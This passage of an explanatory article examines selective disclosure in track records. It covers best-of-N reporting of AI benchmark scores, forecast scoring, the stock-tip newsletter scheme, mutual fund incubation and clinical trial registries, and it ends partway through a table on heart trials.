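# Selective disclosure in the track records of AI developers and forecasters, and how to prevent it

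## How a record can be true and still mislead

Selective disclosure means reporting some results or predictions and withholding others, so that what is reported is true but misleading. Suppose a developer runs a new AI model ten times on a test of 500 programming problems. The model's answers vary a little from run to run, and so do its scores, which average 61 percent and reach 64 percent in the best run. The developer announces only the 64 percent. That figure is true, and the logs of that run would confirm it, but a customer who reads the announcement will expect about 64 percent from the next run and will most likely get something nearer 61.

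The customer doesn't know the denominator, which is the total number of attempts, predictions, model versions or trials from which the developer chose the ones it reported. An honest report would have been "64 percent, the best of ten runs." The same problem arose among fund managers and drug companies long before it became a familiar complaint about AI. *GardenBench* (2026), a proposal for a small daily test of language models, treats it as well documented that model providers often publish their own evaluations selectively.

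### Four ways to do it

The simplest way to mislead with a true record is to leave out the failed attempts. A model's score can vary widely from run to run, even under the same starting conditions. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents that operate ordinary business software, and its testers reset the software to an identical state before every run. On one task, an expense reimbursement, the same Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. Someone who reported only one of these runs could present the model either as a failure or as the equal of Claude Opus, whose best run also scored 0.80.

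Another way is to make contradictory claims to several audiences, or under several names, and later point to the one that came true. In July 2014 a Twitter account that promised to prove corruption at FIFA, football's governing body, seemed to have predicted a day ahead that Germany would win the World Cup final 1–0, with Mario Götze scoring in the second half of extra time. Sports Illustrated reported in *The Twitter account saying FIFA fixed the World Cup is a fraud* (2014) that someone had captured the account's page before its owner deleted the failed guesses. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley pointed out in *Multiple testing, evidence, and football* (2014) that a dated post proves its author made a prediction, but not that the author made no others. He made exceptions for a prediction that many people had passed on before the event, and for a single prediction so improbable that no reasonable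 number of guesses would have hit it, such as Germany's 7–1 win over Brazil in the semi-final. A swindler who sends opposite stock tips to two halves of a mailing list uses the same method, but doesn't need to delete anything.

A developer can also report every attempt but change the measure after seeing the results, which is hard for outsiders to distinguish from an innocent choice. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of GPT-4o reported that the model scored 88.7 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with prompts that had it reason step by step. The rival models in the comparison were tested without such prompts. Lawrence Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, pointed out that GPT-4o scored 87.2 percent under the rivals' conditions. The caption disclosed how OpenAI had prompted its own model, but not that the others had been prompted differently. Readers can't tell whether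 OpenAI chose this comparison before or after it saw the results.

Missing measures are harder still to interpret, because a gap in a table of results is a reason to ask questions but poor evidence of a bad score. Chan also noticed that the GPT-4o announcement covered only six of the ten standard tests that Anthropic had reported for Claude 3, and wondered whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four. But developers can omit scores for other reasons. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU score in the reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, most likely because several leading models now score above 90 on the test, so it barely separates them. Cost or marketing might also explain an omission.

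Lastly, a claim can be hedged, meaning that it is worded so loosely, or paired with so many alternatives, that its author can count almost any outcome as a success. One example is "AI agents will change how companies work over the next few years." Someone who makes such claims will rarely have a failure to hide or delete.

### The arithmetic of the best attempt

Best-of-N reporting means making N attempts and reporting only the best. How much this overstates performance depends on whether attempts are graded pass/fail or scored on a scale.

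Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. A forecaster whose guesses come true one time in ten has a 65 percent chance of being right at least once in ten guesses, and a 94 percent chance in 27.

For scores, the useful quantity is the expected best of N equally good attempts. If the scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the expected best is above the average by a number of standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) that depends only on N. The figures in the middle column come from the statistical table *Expected values of normal order statistics*.

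| Attempts (N) | Expected best, in standard deviations above the average | Chance of at least one success if each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 19% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 41% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 65% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 88% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 94% |

The first few extra attempts raise the expected best score the most. Going from one run to ten adds about one and a half standard deviations, and another seventeen runs add less than half of one. A common shortcut, the standard deviation times √(2 ln N), overestimates the gain for this few attempts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) uses it to estimate how much developers can gain on a public ranking by testing models privately, but for ten attempts the shortcut gives 2.15 standard deviations, while the exact value is 1.54.

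Real runs fit the table well. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran the same AI agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. One agent, built on the open model Qwen3-32B, solved 22.3 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs. The table predicts a best run of

22.3 + 1.54 × 1.8 ≈ 25.1 percent.

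The actual best was 25.2, and the worst was 19.8. A rival with an identical agent who published one ordinary run would appear nearly three points behind. The staff had set the model's randomness to zero for these runs, which in theory should have made them identical. Across the twelve set-ups that Bjarnason and colleagues tried, the gap between the best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

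The success-or-failure formula overstates the gain from extra tries when problems differ in difficulty. Another of their agents solved 34.4 percent of the problems on a single try. Applying the formula to that average gives 88 percent for five tries, but the measured figure was 52.9 percent, because many of the extra tries went to problems that the agent almost never solves. That is still a large gain, and a reader who does not know that the agent had five tries will attribute all of it to ability.

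Reporting only the best score misleads much more when the test is short, because a score on few questions is mostly luck. In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) ran one small language model in eight configurations, which differed in prompting and randomness, and measured how far the best reported score exceeded the true score of the best configuration. When all eight answered the same 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the excess averaged 3.1 points. When each configuration got its own eight questions, it averaged 18.9. The excess was larger partly because each configuration answered fewer questions and partly because the questions weren't shared. An easy set of shared questions raises every configuration's score, so it gives none of them an advantage.

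It is reasonable to try many versions and keep the best. If the versions really differ, the winner is probably better than the rest. The mistake is to publish the score used to choose the winner instead of testing it again, which would give a fair score.

Selection can inflate a score even when everyone reports honestly. An entry tops a public ranking partly through ability and partly through luck with the particular questions. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect of luck on the 173 entries then listed on SWE-bench Verified. Two systems shared the lead at 79.2 percent, and about 0.9 points of that came from selection alone. The top score rose thirteen times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues could correct for selection because they had every entry's result on every problem, so the same correction can't be made when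 nine of ten private runs are missing.

### Scoring forecasts, and choosing which to count

A forecaster can admit doubt without hedging. "A 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow" is uncertain, and yet a long run of such statements can be marked. The usual mark is the Brier score: the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all forecasts. Lower is better. For two forecasts:

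- 70 percent chance of rain, and it rains: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- 20 percent chance of rain, and it stays dry: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

The average Brier score is 0.065, where lower is better and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, counted the error on "rain" and on "no rain" separately, so his figures are double those in use today. He wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters into "playing the system". For any single forecast he succeeded, because forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. But the score does not stop them from choosing which questions go into the average.

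The crudest form of selective disclosure is dropping failed forecasts once the outcomes are known. A forecaster with no skill who calls twenty coin tosses, each with 90 percent confidence, will get about ten right. Each correct call gets a Brier score of 0.01, where 0 is perfect, and each wrong one gets 0.81. The average is 0.41, far worse than the 0.25 from saying 50 percent every time. If the forecaster publishes only the correct calls, the record shows ten forecasts with a nearly perfect average of 0.01.

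A forecaster can also improve a record without deleting anything, by choosing in advance which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) showed in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster who knows and states the true probability *q* of an event has an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.25 for an even chance and 0.09 for a one-in-ten chance. A forecaster with perfect knowledge who answers equal numbers of both kinds of question will therefore average 0.17, but can lower that to 0.09 by skipping the even chances. Once the average is 0.09, any forecast between 30 and 70 percent will worsen it, because even the more favorable outcome scores above 0.09.

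Sempere and Lawsen grant that choosing their own questions may lead forecasters to spend their effort where it does the most good. But two Brier scores are comparable only if they cover the same questions. Some platforms therefore compare each forecaster with the crowd on the questions that the forecaster answered, which removes much of the incentive to choose easy ones. Even then, a forecaster could open fake accounts, have them forecast badly on the same questions, and look better compared with the crowd.

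### Why readers do not simply discount

Withholding bad results can benefit a developer because readers may not be suspicious enough of silence. The standard economic theory of disclosure predicts otherwise. If readers treat all silent sellers alike, the best of them gains by disclosing, then the next best, and so on until only the worst stay silent and everybody knows it. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this on 324 people. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more for high guesses and receivers for accurate ones. Senders showed about 95 percent of the fours and fives, but most of those who drew a two kept quiet. That was their most profitable choice, because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. Play came to match the theory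 only when participants switched roles and learned the number after every round. People who read model announcements rarely learn what the unpublished runs scored.

They also know less than the receivers in the experiment, who knew that there was exactly one number to hide. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) analyses a sender who runs one public experiment and may then run more in private, showing only the results that help. In the model, hidden experiments do harm only when the audience is unsure how many the sender could have run. If the audience knows that the limit is five, the sender can prove that nothing is missing by showing five results.

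Selective disclosure also hurts honest reporters. Gao (2022) observes in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* that it is easier to check that data are real than that they are complete. In her model, senders who disclose everything they have are still suspected of withholding data, because other senders do. A developer that really ran its test only once therefore benefits from being able to prove it.

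### Three questions to ask of a record

Any track record, whether of test scores or of predictions, can be put to the same three questions:

1. Did its author fix the claim before anyone knew the result?
2. Is the record complete?
3. Did the author settle in advance what would count as wrong?

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. The World Cup account made precise claims that could have turned out false, and dates proved it had made them beforehand, but its record was worthless because it was incomplete. A pundit who keeps every column on a public website has a complete and dated record, but may never have written anything that could turn out false.

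Safeguards differ in whether they expose omissions. A registry is a public list, kept by a third party, where researchers record studies or tests before starting them, so that others can see if a result is missing. A commitment scheme is a cryptographic method of fixing a statement now and revealing it later, so that others can check that it hasn't changed. It proves when a prediction was made, even if the prediction must stay secret for a while, but a forecaster can commit to ten contradictory predictions and reveal only one.

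## The stock-tip newsletter scheme and the funds that resemble it

A swindler can build a perfect record of ten stock-market predictions without knowing anything about stocks. He picks a stock and writes to 10,240 people, telling half that it will go up next week and the other half that it will go down. The next week he writes again, but only to the 5,120 who got the right tip, and he splits them in half the same way. After ten rounds, ten people have received ten correct tips in a row. The swindler then offers to sell an eleventh tip to these ten people, who don't know about the other 10,230.

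| Round | People who get a letter | People who have seen only correct tips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,240 | 5,120 |
| 2 | 5,120 | 2,560 |
| 3 | 2,560 | 1,280 |
| 6 | 320 | 160 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 |

The scheme takes 20,460 letters, all but 300 of which go out in the first six rounds. A swindler who stopped after six rounds would have 160 people to sell to instead of ten. The last four rounds add very little postage, but they make sense only if the longer record makes each remaining reader worth at least sixteen times as much.

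### Where the story comes from

The figure of 10,240 comes from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg's parable of the Baltimore stockbroker, in *How Not to Be Wrong* (2014). John Allen Paulos had popularized the story a generation earlier in *Innumeracy*, with 32,000 letters and six rounds. His swindler ends up with 500 believers and asks each for $500, which would bring in $250,000. The science journalist Hans van Maanen writes in *Letters from a clairvoyant* that Paulos got the idea while joking with friends, one of whom had wasted a lot of money on a useless stock newsletter.

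The plot was more than thirty years old by then. In April 1954 the Canadian magazine *Maclean's* printed a short story by Antony Ferry, in which a clerk receives a series of correct predictions by post, including the results of an election and a boxing match, and then bets on a mining stock. Alfred Hitchcock's television series filmed the story in 1957. In both versions a postal official explains the trick. The clerk in the film is one of the last 125 people on the list, and the final prediction, a pure guess, happens to make him rich. Van Maanen asked Ferry's widow where the story came from, but she remembered only that her husband and his colleagues had talked about it at their newspaper.

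A simpler version appeared in 1901, in Edwin Lefèvre's short story *The Tipster*. Gilmartin, a ruined speculator, advises ten clients to sell a stock and ten others to buy it, then takes a share of the winners' profits. He tells the losers that a traitor inside the deal has cost him money too. Later he telegraphs scores of people to buy and scores to sell. He keeps writing to his losers, and one of them gets the wrong tip six times in a row. Lefèvre calls this bad luck, but if Gilmartin sent six random tips to each of 64 clients, he should expect about one client to get only wrong tips. People learn to avoid him, a problem the later versions solve by never writing to a loser again.

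None of these writers was describing a court case, and there appears to be no record of a prosecution for the full scheme, with its repeated halving. Ellenberg looked for a real example, and the closest he found was a television program, *The System* (2008). For the program, the British magician Derren Brown sent horse-racing tips to 7,776 people, dividing the tips evenly among the six horses in each race. After five races, one woman had received five winning tips, and Brown then explained the trick on air.

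Email should have made the scheme nearly free to run. Yet *Predictions about the prediction scam* (Pun, Parsons and colleagues, 2008) noted that it was conspicuously missing online, although many other old confidence tricks had moved there. One likely reason is that a tipster can get the same result by falsely claiming to have inside information, which works on the first phone call and requires no track record. According to the Department of Justice, Cory Zeidman, who pleaded guilty in a sports-betting fraud, used fake names and high-pressure sales tactics and led bettors to believe that his organization had such information.

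### What ten correct tips are worth

Ten correct tips in a row can be real evidence of skill, provided that the tipster publishes one tip a week where everyone can see it. Suppose that a skilled tipster is right 80 percent of the time and a guesser 50 percent. Their chances of getting ten in a row are:

- skilled tipster: 0.8^10 ≈ 0.107
- guesser: 0.5^10 ≈ 0.00098

A perfect record is therefore about 110 times as likely from the skilled tipster. How much it should convince a reader also depends on how rare skill is. If one tipster in 1,000 is skilled, a million tipsters include 1,000 skilled ones and 999,000 guessers. About 107 of the skilled tipsters and 976 of the guessers will get ten in a row, so the chance that a tipster with a perfect record is skilled is

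107 / (107 + 976) ≈ 0.10.

The record has raised the chance of skill from 0.1 percent to about 10 percent, so about nine in ten tipsters with such a record are just lucky, even though nobody has cheated. On the same assumptions, skill becomes more likely than luck only after fifteen correct tips in a row.

The swindler's ten chosen readers see a record that looks far better than an honest expert could usually show them. A tipster who is right 80 percent of the time will typically get eight out of ten. A skilled tipster is only about seven times as likely as a guesser to get that result, so it raises the chance that the tipster is skilled from 0.1 percent to 0.7 percent.

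The same ten correct tips are no evidence of skill when they come from the swindler. Whichever way the stock moves, exactly ten of his 10,240 readers will get a perfect series, whether or not he is skilled. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 instead of 110, the chance that he is skilled stays at one in 1,000, and his eleventh tip is no better than a coin toss.

A reader cannot detect this from the letters, which are genuine, dated and correct. Receiving a perfect series isn't a clue either, because each person on the swindler's list has a 1 in 1,024 chance of that, the same as a reader of an honest guesser. But an honest guesser's readers all see the same tips, including the mistakes, whereas the swindler's readers see different tips, and two of them could expose him by comparing letters. Someone who can't find another reader should at least ask why a stranger would send valuable information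 privately, for free, to a person who never asked for it.

### Deleting the wrong guesses

On social media, the scheme doesn't need a mailing list. Sports Illustrated described how anyone could have faked the predictions of the 2014 World Cup final by locking a Twitter account so that outsiders couldn't read it, posting every possible outcome, deleting the wrong ones after the match and unlocking the account. *'FIFA Corruption' Twitter Account, Predictions Are Fake, Screenshots Reveal* (IBTimes, 2014) included the screenshots that exposed the account behind them. Its deleted posts included predictions that Argentina would win on penalties and that Toni Kroos would score.

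Making four separate predictions made the account look more impressive, but it also made the trick easier. Lumley pointed out that none of the four was improbable by itself, and that a few dozen plausible posts on each of several accounts could easily leave such a set behind. Covering ten scorelines, twenty scorers and four ways for the match to end would take 34 separate posts, but it would take 800 if each post had to name the score, the scorer and the ending together.

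The trick was exposed within hours, but the exposure reached far fewer people than the surviving predictions did. Users shared each of those predictions at least 50,000 times, while an early post showing the deleted ones got little more than a thousand shares.

### Funds that open after they have succeeded

Investment companies can legally do something similar with mutual funds, which pool the money of many investors. In fund incubation, a company starts several small funds with its own or its employees' money and runs them privately. It then opens some of them to the public and closes the rest. Customers see a new fund with an excellent first year or two, and the company doesn't have to mention the funds it closed.

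*Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) found that incubated funds beat ordinary funds by 3.5 percent, after adjustment for risk, before they opened to the public. Once open, they attracted more money than other funds, but their advantage disappeared. The record that investors had relied on did not predict how the fund would perform with their money in it.

Incubation is hard to study because the funds that never opened to the public are hard to find. In *Does Alpha Really Matter?*, Evans (2009) first identified the successful funds by looking for those whose returns entered the two main fund databases well after the funds had started, and in which the fund company itself had owned more than a quarter of the shares in the meantime. For example, Putnam Investments owned all of the Putnam Research Fund in August 1995 and remained a principal shareholder until 1998. Evans then searched the regulatory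 filings of the companies that had opened such funds for other funds they had started and closed. Securities law required the companies to keep those histories on file, though few customers would look there.

Evans found 172 funds that had opened and 55 that had closed. During incubation, the opened funds returned an average of 1.31 percent a month and the closed ones 0.18 percent, a gap of more than 13 percentage points a year. After he adjusted for risk, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. The companies seem to have chosen the funds with the highest raw returns, which can come from taking more risk or from holding whatever kind of stock was rising. Evans thinks they chose this way because customers look at raw returns too.

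The selection was much milder than in the newsletter scheme, since about three out of four of these funds reached the public. The true share may be lower, because Evans searched for closed funds only at companies where he had already found a successful one. *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?* (Shirley and Stark, 2016) also found that the average incubated fund did better than other funds, by up to 3.41 percent a year, but that many of those that opened had done badly in incubation. Companies tended to open these weaker funds in categories that were attracting a lot of money, where a fund with a poor record could apparently still earn fees.

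A company can also produce a star fund by chance in public, by opening many funds with very different strategies. After a few years, one of them is likely to be near the top of the rankings. The University of Michigan's *Mutual fund investors* warns that a star also brings new money to the company's other funds, and that companies that open funds this way usually have poor investment ability. The failures are visible in this case, but a customer has to look for them because the advertisement will show the star.

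Funds also disappear after they open, usually by merging into another fund. Evans found that among US stock funds between 1995 and 2002, a fund whose return over the past year was one standard deviation above average was about three quarters as likely to close as an average one. Averaging the records of only the funds that still exist therefore overstates how well investors did, an error called survivorship bias. The bias grows with time because more funds have dropped out. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues estimated in *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002) that it adds 0.07 percentage points a year to average returns in one-year samples, but about one point a year in samples longer than fifteen years.

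### A fund that won with 400 shares at a time

An incubated fund's success may also not last because the company gave it advantages that only a small private fund could have. *Van Kampen Investment Advisory Corp. and Alan Sachtleben* (1999), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), details how this happened at the investment firm Van Kampen.

Van Kampen's Growth Fund held between $200,000 and $380,000 for most of 1996, nearly all of it from the company and people connected with it. It returned 61.99 percent that year, twenty percentage points more than the next-best fund in its category. More than half of the gain came from 31 "hot" initial public offerings, in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time and the price immediately jumps. The fund bought only 100 to 400 shares in each. A $20 rise on 400 shares earns $8,000, which adds 2.7 percent to a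 fund of $300,000 but less than 0.01 percent to one of $110 million.

Van Kampen opened the fund to the public on February 3, 1997, and advertised its 61.99 percent return and first-place ranking. Within six weeks the fund grew to about $110 million, and by March 14 the number of shareholders had risen from 14 to 14,883. The chief investment officer, Alan Sachtleben, already had an internal study attributing about a third of the return to public offerings, but told neither the fund's trustees nor the company's senior officers about it. The fund's half-yearly report credited its success to technology, financial services and health care, and gave as examples four profitable shares, none of which came from a public offering.

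Van Kampen paid a $100,000 penalty and Sachtleben paid $25,000, without admitting most of the findings. According to the SEC's *Van Kampen Investment Advisory Corp. and Former Senior Official Censured and Fined* (1999), this was the first case of its kind. The SEC faulted Van Kampen for not mentioning the public offerings and did not accuse it of hiding failed funds. A company that opened its best fund out of ten and truthfully explained how that fund made its money would not have committed the same offense.

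*Star Creation* (2009), by the law professors Alan Palmiter and Ahmed Taha, described the gap in the SEC's rules. The rules stopped a company from advertising returns a fund had earned before it was registered. But a company could register a fund first, wait to see how it did, and advertise it only if it did well, without telling customers how many other funds it had tried. It could also choose which results to show from predecessor funds, similar funds and private accounts. Palmiter and Taha wanted the SEC either to make companies disclose the selection or to ban incubation.

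### Following newsletters from the outside

The best remedy for selective disclosure by investment newsletters has been for an outsider to record all their tips. In 1980 Mark Hulbert started the Hulbert Financial Digest, which subscribed to newsletters and calculated how an investor who followed their advice would have done. Publishers could still advertise their best tips, but they could no longer hide the bad ones, because Hulbert had recorded them when they arrived. Researchers could then study newsletters that had gone out of business as well as those still advertising.

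The newsletters performed much worse than their advertisements suggested. Graham and Harvey (1996) studied 237 newsletter strategies that told readers how to divide their money between stocks and cash from 1980 to 1992. Holding more stocks usually raises returns because it adds risk, so they compared each strategy with a fixed mix of stocks and cash whose value fluctuated just as much. Only a few strategies beat their fixed mix on average, and some of those would have done so by luck.

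Metrick (1999) reconstructed the portfolios of 153 newsletters from the individual purchases and sales they recommended, and found no significant evidence that they could pick stocks that beat the market as a whole. He also found no sign that newsletters with good recent results went on to do well in the following months, so even a complete and accurate record of success did not help someone choosing a newsletter to predict its next result.

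These studies could not detect every kind of skill. A newsletter with a small real advantage might need decades of tips to prove it, and investors could have moved prices before a slow subscriber acted. But the studies included the advice that turned out badly, which the swindler's readers don't see. Hulbert's method works only for newsletters that send every subscriber the same advice. A tipster who sent opposite letters to different addresses would look like an ordinary guesser to Hulbert, and would drop him from the mailing list after the first wrong tip.

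### Rules for advertising a record

From 1961 until it adopted its present rule in 2020, the SEC dealt with selective tips quite directly. An investment adviser who advertised a profitable past recommendation had to provide, or offer to provide, a list of all recommendations from at least the past year. The present rule, known as the marketing rule, instead requires advisers to present specific advice and past results in a "fair and balanced" way. That gives advisers more freedom, and gives a reader less to check. But the rule also has several precise requirements that make it harder to choose a flattering part of the record:

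- **Prescribed periods.** An adviser who advertises results must show them for the past one, five and ten years, or since the portfolio began if it is younger. The periods must run at least to the end of the last calendar year, so the adviser can't stop the clock after a good one. Private funds are exempt.
- **Extracted performance.** An adviser may show the results of a part of a portfolio, such as its technology stocks, but must provide or offer the results of the whole portfolio as well.
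- **Related performance.** An adviser who shows the results of similar portfolios must include all of them, unless leaving some out makes the results no better to any important degree.
- **Hypothetical performance.** This covers results that no real portfolio achieved, including backtests, which apply a strategy to past prices. The adviser must have procedures to ensure that such figures suit the audience, and must explain the assumptions and risks behind them.

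A backtest needs particular care because an adviser can try hundreds of strategies on the same past prices in an afternoon and advertise the best. Even if the adviser explains the winning strategy's assumptions, readers won't know how many other strategies failed.

The marketing rule covers neither of the practices that this section began with. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that genuine newsletters offering the same general advice to everyone fall outside the law on investment advisers, although the ordinary laws against fraud still apply. Mutual fund advertisements have their own rules, which also require results for one-, five- and ten-year periods. But a fund can show its whole history since registration and still leave out funds that started alongside it and have since closed.

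The Global Investment Performance Standards, a voluntary code from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, come closer to requiring firms to disclose all their results. A firm that claims to comply must put every actual, fee-paying account it manages at its own discretion into at least one composite, which is a group of accounts that follow the same strategy. The firm reports the composite's results, so it can't advertise one lucky client's account as typical. When a client leaves, the account's past results stay in the composite. The firm must show at least five years of results, or its whole history if that is shorter, and build up to ten.

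Even so, a firm has some choice over what to include. It defines its own composites and decides which accounts are too unusual to count because of a client's restrictions. It can also leave out accounts that it funds with its own money, because they pay no fee, and most incubation starts with such accounts. The standards recommend that an outside verifier check the firm's work but do not require it.

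Evidence that either set of rules works is limited. The SEC has enforced the marketing rule. In 2023 it penalized Titan Global Capital Management, which had advertised annualized returns of up to 2,700 percent for a cryptocurrency strategy by assuming that three weeks of hypothetical results would continue for a year. But such cases don't show how many misleading records remain. Comparing firms that follow the voluntary standards with firms that don't also reveals little, because a firm with a good complete record has more reason to adopt them.

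The clearest measured success came from starting the record later. Evans found that the reversal after opening inflates the average returns in fund databases, and that leaving out small funds does not remove this bias. But the bias disappeared when he left out very young funds, or ignored all returns from before a fund received its ticker, the short code that investors use to look it up. A company can still incubate as many funds as it likes, but it no longer gets credit for picking the winners afterward, because the private months are gone from the data.

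## Clinical trial registries

A drug company can select its results as the fund companies did, by running several trials and publishing only the ones that went well. Readers of medical journals can't tell how many trials are missing, but in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually can. Before the FDA approves a new drug, the manufacturer must give it the results of all the mid-stage and late-stage trials, which test whether the drug works. The manufacturer must also have submitted its plan for each trial in advance, including what it would measure and how it would analyze the data. It therefore can't hide a failed trial from the FDA or quietly change the measure of success. Doctors relied on journals, which had no such protection.

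### What the FDA saw and what doctors read

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared FDA reviews with journal articles for twelve antidepressants, including Prozac, Paxil and Zoloft. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. Some of the reviews came from colleagues who had used freedom-of-information law. The researchers searched for a journal article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturer if they found none.

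| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive, against the FDA's verdict | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Published articles covered 51 antidepressant trials, of which 48 (94 percent) appeared positive. The FDA reviewed 74 trials, including the unpublished ones, and judged 38 (51 percent) positive. The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, so size doesn't explain why they weren't published.

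In the eleven articles that contradicted the FDA, the outcome the company had chosen in advance as its main test did not show a statistically significant effect. Nine left that result out, and two gave more prominence to a better one.

Turner and colleagues also calculated how much the drugs seemed to help, by comparing patients on the drug with patients on a placebo (a dummy pill). The drugs beat the placebo by 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and by 0.41 in the journals, about a third more. The missing trials account for a little over half of that gap, because the FDA's data on the published trials alone give 0.37. The rest comes from how the articles presented their results. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing articles or journals had rejected them.

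*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Of the drugs' 30 trials, 15 were positive, and all of those appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, seven appeared as failures, six never appeared, and two appeared only in a joint article. That article used a different method of handling patients who dropped out and reported a positive result for the two trials together.

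Reporting was still clearly better for the newer drugs. Journals accurately reported 47 percent of their unsuccessful trials, compared with 11 percent for the older drugs. (The 11 percent is 4 out of 37 trials in the follow-up, where the first study had 3 out of 36.) The exaggeration of the drugs' benefit fell from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations, and to about zero when the researchers included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

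Public registration may have helped. The follow-up gives a registry number for 22 of the 30 trials, and all 22 appeared in a journal in some form, while six of the other eight never did. But the unregistered trials may be older, from years when companies felt less pressure to register or publish. Both failures in the joint article had registry numbers, so registration did not ensure honest reporting. Turner and colleagues think that registries and the rules around them played a major part in the improvement, but grant that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have brought about much of it anyway.

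### What a registry records

A public registry lets everyone see the kind of list that the FDA had. The World Health Organization (WHO) sets the standards for an international network of registries. These standards require 24 items of information about each trial, including the treatment, the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial), the planned number of participants and the date the first one joins.

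The most important item for preventing selective disclosure is the primary outcome, the main result by which researchers will judge the treatment. They must name what they will measure, how, and when. WHO's example is depression, as measured by the Beck Depression Score, 18 weeks after the end of treatment. If researchers could enter just "depression", they could try five questionnaires at four times and report the best of the twenty results. Even with a useless drug, if each result independently had a 5 percent chance of looking like a success, the chance of at least one success would be 64 percent (1 − 0.95^20). In practice the chance would be lower, because a patient who does well on one questionnaire tends to do well on the others.

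WHO (2009) also has rules for the body that keeps the registry. It must be not-for-profit and have government support, and it must check that the trial and the person registering it exist. It must try to stop anyone from registering the same trial twice, which would make the denominator too large. Researchers can change an entry, for example if recruitment is slow, but the registry must keep a public record of the changes. It must never remove a trial, so researchers can't delete their failures as the World Cup account deleted its wrong guesses. If the registry closes, another one takes over its records.

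### The journals' rule and the law

The United States opened its registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) cites two later scandals as examples of selective reporting. In 2004, GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit over suppressed results showing that Paxil increased suicidal thoughts in children. Merck and Pfizer faced criticism for withholding evidence that a group of painkillers, including Merck's Vioxx, raised the risk of heart disease.

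Companies wanted to publish their trials in medical journals, so the journals could set conditions. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its eleven member journals would not consider unregistered trials. Researchers had to register any trial that began enrolling patients after July 1, 2005, at or before the start of enrollment, and they had until September 13 to register older trials. ClinicalTrials.gov held 13,153 trials before the policy and 22,714 a month after it took effect, according to the editors' 2007 review, *Clinical trial registration*. By April 2007 it held more than 40,000.

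A company that registers a trial only when it submits an article already knows the result, and can leave its failures unregistered. ICMJE's *Clinical Trials*, the current version of the registration policy, therefore requires registration before the first patient agrees to take part. It also disallows entries that have uninformative answers or that the public can't see. Editors may make exceptions, but these should be rare, and the journal should publish an explanation for each one.

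The journals could make companies announce their trials, but could not make them publish the results. In 2007 Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act, which requires sponsors to post the main results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of a trial's completion, whether or not a journal publishes them. The law covers most trials of drugs and medical devices that have a connection to the United States, but not the small early trials that mainly test safety. According to *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a public tracker from the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford, the law came fully into force only for results due after January 2018. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that in February 2020 a federal court extended it to trials from the preceding decade.

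### Heart trials before and after 2000

If researchers used to choose their main result after seeing the data, registration should make successful trials rarer. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found that success became much rarer among 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) helped fund all 55, and each cost more than $500,000 a year.

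| When the main article appeared | Trials | Benefit | No clear effect | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 (none registered before publication) | 30 | 17 (57%) | 12 | 1 |
| 2000 to 2012 (all registered before publication) | 25 | 2 (8%) | 22 | 1 |

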